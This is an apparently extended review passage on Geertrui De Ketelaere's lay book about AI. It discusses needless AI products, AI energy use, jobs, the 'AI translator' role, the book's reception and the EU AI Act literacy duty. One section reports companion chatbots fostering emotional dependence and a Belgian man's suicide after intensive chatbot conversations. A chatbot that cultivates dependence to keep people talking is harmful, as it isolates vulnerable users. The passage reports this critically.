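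De Ketelaere says that researchers need to guard against misuse. This is hard because a formula looks the same whatever its later use, and if researchers had kept every result to themselves, Koike would have had no sorter. She also asks people not to blame only the engineers when something goes wrong, since they are one part of a complex whole. That is fair, but it leaves open who should act once the code is online. Its makers can do little by then, so the task falls mostly to lawmakers, who can forbid a particular use without forbidding the research.

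### A toothbrush, and the electricity bill

Some AI does no obvious harm but is unnecessary. The book's example is a Colgate electric toothbrush with sensors that let users know where to brush more. Buyle calls it a nice feature but shares De Ketelaere's doubt that anybody needs AI in a toothbrush. She notices that customers have come to expect some form of AI in new products, and that companies promise more than they can deliver because they want to use the term. People then do the promised AI work by hand behind the scenes.

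A digital toothbrush may well help someone who keeps missing the same molar, but De Ketelaere objects that buyers don't weigh this benefit against what they give up. In 2022 she told the European Science-Media Hub that people start using one without reading about its impact on their privacy. She wants society to adopt AI only where it clearly adds value.

Needless AI also uses energy. Buyle admitted that she had worried little about hardware when she began writing algorithms, because processors kept getting faster and she could train her models without major changes in about 80% of cases. She took from the hardware chapter that AI is becoming an everyday commodity and will use more energy as a result, which too few entrepreneurs think about. She also gave an example of the opposite effect, in which companies with many freezers let AI cool them a little further when their solar panels produce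 a lot of power. This lowers the companies' energy bills and relieves the grid.

In December 2020, De Ketelaere and Axel Nackaerts called in *De Tijd* for an energy label and for more efficient AI systems. Two months later their employer, imec, published a similar argument, *AI uses too much energy*, by Jo De Boeck, who oversees the institute's strategy. He distinguishes between training a model, which happens once, and using it, which continues as long as people ask it questions. He cites a calculation that training one language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes, and adds that use overtakes training after about a million questions. Those two numbers cannot belong to the same system, because together they would mean 284 grams per question. That is roughly what a car emits over two kilometres, and far too much for a question to a voice assistant.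 His general point still holds, since emissions from using a popular model will eventually exceed those from training it.

De Boeck is more convincing on the remedies. Engineers can remove the parts of a network that barely affect the result, which cuts the number of calculations by 30 to 50%. With further adjustments to the model, they can cut power use by more than 90%. They can also have the device do the calculations itself, so that a toothbrush, for example, wouldn't have to send its owner's data to a data centre.

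A label for AI would be harder to design than one for refrigerators. A refrigerator does much the same thing every day, but the energy for an AI answer depends on the model, the length of the answer and the data centre. The label would also need figures that only the suppliers have. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *AI fast becoming biggest energy consumer* (2025), on research by the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao, warns that AI is becoming one of the largest energy consumers in the digital world, with too little oversight and transparency. This is a good argument for De Ketelaere's proposal, because a label would require suppliers to measure and publish their consumption.

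In 2022 De Ketelaere put the emissions of AI and the internet of things (everyday devices with an internet connection) at about 2% of carbon dioxide emissions. *Can energy-hungry AI help cut our energy use?* (2025), from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gives 2 to 4% for all digital technology, so she probably attributed most of the sector's emissions to one part of it. She was still right that energy use is a concern. EPFL compares the consumption of the world's roughly 11,000 data centres to that of France in 2022, and says that an answer from ChatGPT takes ten times as much electricity as an ordinary Google search. In June 2025 De Ketelaere objected on Belgian radio when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed how little energy a single question uses. She pointed to the rapid growth in use and to the energy needed for training. Her objection holds even if Altman's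 figure is correct, because billions of questions together use a lot of energy.

### Four kinds of task

The chapter on automated decisions opens with the question "Is AI stealing our jobs?" and spends two pages on it. According to the introduction, the original vision was that machines would take over dull, dirty and dangerous tasks. The field later added a fourth D, for difficult. Buyle presents all four as the original dream, but the order matters because few people would insist on keeping dangerous work, while difficult tasks include work people have studied for and take pride in. AI has since made its most spectacular progress on these tasks.

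Buyle calls the book's answer on jobs nuanced, and says in this context that the book is about human *and* machine, despite its title. The cucumber farm fits this description. Koike's machine took on a dull task but made so many mistakes that the farm still needed his mother's eye. It is less clear that this arrangement lasts once the machine stops making mistakes. Whether human and machine work side by side depends on how well the machine works, what it costs and what people want.

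Buyle recommends investing in skills that computers lack and probably will for a long time, such as empathy and original thinking. In 2022 she already saw the image generator DALL·E 2 and the language model GPT-3 moving towards creative work, but she expected them to complement people. She could not imagine an AI system doing what the artist Banksy did when he shredded his own *Girl with Balloon*, after which its value rose from an estimated seven million to twenty-five million. The example is better evidence about fame than about creativity, because an AI system could propose the same stunt, but the buyers were paying for a work by Banksy.

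### A risk the book does not list

Neither the fears in the introduction nor the chapter headings include emotional dependence on chatbots. This is understandable for 2020, when a program like Eugene could barely keep up a five-minute conversation. Dependence also differs from the harm done by Amazon's screener, which failed at its task. A companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, can cause dependence by working as its makers intended.

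On her website, De Ketelaere describes these systems as "endlessly available, endlessly agreeable, and impossible to disappoint". They also remember what matters to the user. A human friend is sometimes tired or busy and occasionally disagrees, so a lonely person may come to prefer the chatbot and then see even less of other people. In the podcast Pondering AI, she discussed how humanlike AI has arrived at a time of heightened social and personal anxiety. By November 2026, the Flemish soap opera *Thuis* had a storyline, introduced in VRT's *Verliefd op een chatbot*, in which a man called Andreas grows attached to his AI companion and seeks out the people around him less.

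De Ketelaere came to the subject through the death of a Belgian man, whose family contacted her soon after she explained ChatGPT on Flemish television in January 2023. He had died by suicide after intensive conversations with a companion chatbot from the American company Chai Research. The family did not want to speak out themselves and asked her to make the case public. *La Libre Belgique* published their account on 28 March 2023, and the next day it printed an open letter in which some fifty academics asked lawmakers to protect people from manipulative AI. De Ketelaere and Nathalie Smuha, whom she had interviewed for the ethics chapter, were among the five people who led the writing of the letter. One case cannot establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death, but it was reason enough to ask what the company had tested before it released the product.

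De Ketelaere then founded the Safe AI Companion Collective with three other experts. That summer it filed complaints against Chai Research with the Belgian Data Protection Authority and the federal economy ministry. She later studied the conversations and data files of people who had become dependent on chatbots. She found terms such as "experiment" and "make hidden from user" in files that OpenAI had sent to users at their request, and took them as a sign that the company experiments on its users. The terms are suggestive, but software companies routinely compare versions of a product, and the terms alone do not show what OpenAI was testing or whether it affected anyone's wellbeing. Only the company can clarify this, which supports her demand for openness.

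Her book on the subject, *Loop niet in de val van de chatbot*, came out in March 2026, and an English edition, *The Chatbot Trap*, followed the same year. De Ketelaere wants full transparency from the companies, stricter rules, and an official body that affected families can turn to. She has not called for a ban. Transparency will probably help regulators more than people who are already dependent, since many of them know they are talking to a machine. Stricter rules matter more for them, especially if the rules limit how far a company may go to keep someone talking.

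## The call for AI translators and the book's reception in Flanders

De Ketelaere's main remedy for biased, misused and unexplained systems is a new profession, the AI translator. In September 2019, more than a year before the book came out, she told the Flemish business website Bloovi that AI translators had a great future. She then meant people who could turn a company's business problem into a task for AI. In the book, translators also work with lawyers, citizens and governments.

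### Why she thinks AI needs translators

De Ketelaere knows from her work that managers answer for AI systems they do not understand and that engineers too often ignore the social consequences. She argues that technical rules cannot solve this problem because engineers cannot foresee every use of a system, so other disciplines have to join the debate. But lawyers, managers, citizens and engineers ask different questions about the same system, and somebody has to explain each group's questions and concerns to the others. De Ketelaere concludes that AI has too many specialists and too few generalists. She finds it ironic that Google Translate works quite well while people who can translate AI are so scarce.

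She does not give enough support here for the step from involving more disciplines to needing translators. If engineers overlook things that a lawyer would notice, a company could invite a lawyer. She gave a better reason in 2022, when she told the European Science-Media Hub how the confusion had arisen. AI was a purely academic subject when she started in the early 1990s. About ten years later, businesses became interested and brought phrases such as "data is the new oil", and then governments added the language of rules, laws and ethics. By her account, these groups now discuss AI together but no longer understand each other, so inviting a lawyer would not be enough.

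She also writes that AI projects fail most often in the step from the technology to its use in the real world, but she gives no figures to support this. Someone who works between engineers and managers will see many failures of this kind, and fewer models that never worked. Amazon's CV screener would probably have failed even with an excellent translator, since its recommendations were close to random.

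De Ketelaere's diagram places the translator in the middle of six groups, including citizens, technologists and governments. Lawyers are missing from the diagram, although she mentions them in the text. If every pair of groups talked directly, they would need fifteen separate conversations, but they need only six if each group talks to the translator. However, a translator who misunderstands the technologists will pass the same mistake on to the other five groups.

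The translator's tasks include checking an algorithm for possible harm before it goes online and telling managers when a product does not need AI. Colgate's AI toothbrush, for example, may not have needed it.

By 2022 De Ketelaere had extended the translator's role to the arts, because technical explanations bore some people. Her example was *Data Broker*, an installation in which the Belgian artist Dries Depoorter collects and shares private data about himself and about strangers he found on the internet. She said it shows what she cannot show in a book. She may be right, but a translator also has to take people's worries back to the engineers, which an installation cannot do.

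### Can a generalist judge an AI system?

Celina Buyle, the AI adviser in VLAIO's podcast, agreed when her host suggested that she was one of the translators De Ketelaere was looking for. She admitted that people with her training do not know every specialism in depth and could not do the specialists' work themselves, but said they can talk to everyone and connect them. Later in the conversation, though, she said that a translator must know about data and how algorithms work, as well as what the data means for the business.

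Buyle knows a good deal about both. She studied business engineering in Ghent and chose a master's programme that was essentially data science, as only eight of about 200 students did at the time. She then worked as a data scientist, and she still builds small AI tools for her colleagues. De Ketelaere also came from a technical background. Both are former specialists who learned to talk to people outside their field. It is much less certain that someone without technical training could become a translator by starting with a book for lay readers.

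Still, a generalist can get quite far with good questions. De Ketelaere suggested several to MultiMinds for companies to answer before they build anything. Will the system decide about an object or a person? Does the decision affect an individual or a group, and are the effects immediate or long-term? The answers help a company decide whether the system should run without human intervention. Recommendations in a web shop do little harm. A personalised news feed may not affect a reader straight away but could polarise society over the years. She wants companies to tell users about this risk, much as patients learn about a medicine's long-term effects. A system that selects the best candidate for a job is risky from the start.

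None of these questions requires mathematics, and asking them would have shown that Amazon's project was risky before anyone had trained a model. But someone still had to examine the software's scores to discover that it penalised the word "women's". De Ketelaere also gives the example of a face recognition model that a company trains in Western countries and uses in Asia. The model will make painful errors, which she blames on a data scientist who did not get the proper context from the business. A translator could prevent this by asking where the company plans to use the model, but the data scientist would have to measure how much worse it performs there.

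The translator is therefore more useful for knowing what to ask the specialists, and noticing when they have answered a different question, than for judging algorithms. De Ketelaere's wording implies a larger role. But according to Buyle, she also recommends multidisciplinary teams, because people with a humanities background look at a system's input and output quite differently from a programmer, who wants to know whether the algorithm runs optimally and predicts well. A translator in such a team does not have to judge anything alone.

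Chatbots have since taken over part of the explaining. A lawyer can ask one to explain overfitting with examples from case law and will usually get a decent answer, which would have been hard to imagine in 2020, when De Ketelaere made her remark about Google Translate. However, chatbots mostly answer the questions people ask them, and the managers at the energy supplier did not realise they had anything to ask.

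### When people understand each other and still disagree

De Ketelaere fully understood why the doctors in Auckland rejected her system for inducing labour, but they still could not agree. Her last years at SAS are an even clearer example of a conflict that understanding did not resolve. She had doubts about her own work with customers' data, so the engineer, the manager and the critic were all the same person. The conflict remained even though there was nothing left to translate.

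Better explanation helps when people wrongly believe they must choose between two things. A manager may assume that the company can either learn from its customers' data or respect their privacy, but not both. De Ketelaere pointed MultiMinds to federated learning, in which the algorithm is sent to the data, so a company can train a model on data from thousands of phones without collecting it in one place. An AI translator who knows this technique can offer something to both the company and its customers, though it will not satisfy customers who do not want the company to predict their behaviour at all.

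For such a customer, being able to refuse matters more. De Ketelaere told the European Science-Media Hub that citizens ultimately decide whether to accept a technology, and gave the example of Google's smart glasses, which people rejected because the designers had forgotten to involve the community. People could choose not to buy the glasses, but a loan applicant cannot refuse an algorithm that her bank uses for every loan, however well she understands it. A translator employed by the bank might take up her complaint, but might find it hard to advise against a system that makes money. De Ketelaere does not discuss who should employ translators, or what happens when managers ignore them.

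The best reply on De Ketelaere's behalf is that people cannot defend an interest they do not know they have. Their interest must first be explained to them, and then the conflict must go to someone with the power to settle it. She did both in 2023, when she and her colleagues warned the public about companion chatbots and took their complaints to the authorities.

### Reviews, interviews and ratings

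Little has been written or said about the book, and most of it is friendly. Paul Van Aelst reviewed it in September 2022 for the Humanistisch Verbond, a Flemish association of secular humanists. He called it an accessible introduction and singled out its case for translators who get engineers talking to lawyers and managers.

VLAIO's podcast, from the same year, was a conversation about the book rather than a review. The host, Werner Vanhorebeek, found its division of AI into software, data, hardware and the people who use it clarifying. He calls himself a notorious layman, so this is good evidence that the book works for its intended readers. Buyle recommended it to entrepreneurs, including those who think they already know everything about AI, because it also covers pitfalls and responsible use. She was not a neutral judge of the translator idea, since she said it was exactly what she had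 trained for, but her work does show demand for it. AI comes up with about 90% of the companies she advises, partly because it is her specialty, and they include florists and garage owners. She sometimes plays devil's advocate with their plans.

The press seems to have been more interested in the author than in the book. *La Libre Belgique* interviewed De Ketelaere in May 2021, when the French edition came out, under a headline about the need to make AI everyone's business. *Trends* published a long interview that October. *De Tijd* had printed her opinion piece on energy. No review in *De Tijd*, *De Standaard*, *Knack*, *Trends* or *Data News* has been found, although there may be one in a newspaper's archive.

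Much of the other coverage is promotional. MultiMinds ended its interview by telling readers to get a copy. nexxworks, which gave away the opening chapter, introduced De Ketelaere as a speaker at its bootcamp. The Dutch online library's entry for the e-book contains only the publisher's blurb.

By May 2026, De Ketelaere's English edition had an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 on Goodreads, based on 21 ratings. Five readers gave it five stars, eleven gave it four and five gave it three. Goodreads is international, so these readers were not necessarily Flemish. Christina Stathopoulos, who works in the field, called the book incredibly useful for novices and still worth reading for people like herself. She also mentioned a "nerd index" with more technical detail in every section.

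The only substantial criticism comes from a reader who posts as Reyer. In January 2025 he wrote in Dutch that the book was pleasant and clearly worded but contained nothing that one does not hear elsewhere. This is a little harsh, since he also credited De Ketelaere with covering subjects that most writers pass over, such as the energy consumption of AI and the intelligence of animals and plants. But his criticism does apply to the book's seven commandments for AI, though he seems not to have noticed. He found them sharper than the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in 2019. The commandments cover human rights and autonomy, safety, personal data, openness, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. The European Commission's expert group on AI had published seven requirements on the same subjects, in the same order,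 in April 2019. De Ketelaere may well credit the group, whose work was coordinated by Nathalie Smuha, one of her interviewees. The lack of originality is not a serious fault in an introduction, because widely accepted principles serve lay readers better than original ones.

Another Goodreads user, Katrien, gave up on the book in March 2025, mainly because she lacked time, but also because she could take a course on AI instead. A month earlier, European law had begun to require companies to take steps to improve their employees' knowledge of AI.

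### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original text, reproduced in SAIG's *For organisations* (2026), required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they could so that their employees, and anyone else who operated or used the systems for them, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

In November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus for AI, a package of amendments meant to reduce the administrative burden on businesses, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal would have scrapped the companies' duty and required member states and the Commission to promote AI literacy among companies instead, according to a Dutch parliamentary paper in the Officiële bekendmakingen.

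The final version of the Omnibus left the duty with companies but made it lighter. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) reports that it entered into force three days later as Regulation 2026/1744. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that they do not have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. In practice, the duty can require very little. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, tells freelancers that a one-page note is enough and that they need no certificate.

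The article addresses the first problem in De Ketelaere's argument, that people work with AI systems they do not understand. An energy supplier that uses AI now has to address this. It is less clear whether the duty covers the managers De Ketelaere worried about most, because a director can be responsible for a system without ever operating or using it. A course that teaches engineers only how to use the tools will not make them think about social consequences.

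Article 4 of the AI Act does not require translators. Each company can train its own people, and nobody has to relay questions between citizens, engineers and lawyers. Citizens lose most from this. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the people a system affects, but the duty in Article 4 covers only those who work for the company or on its behalf. A bank can therefore meet its obligation by training its loan officers, without explaining the algorithm to the applicants they reject.
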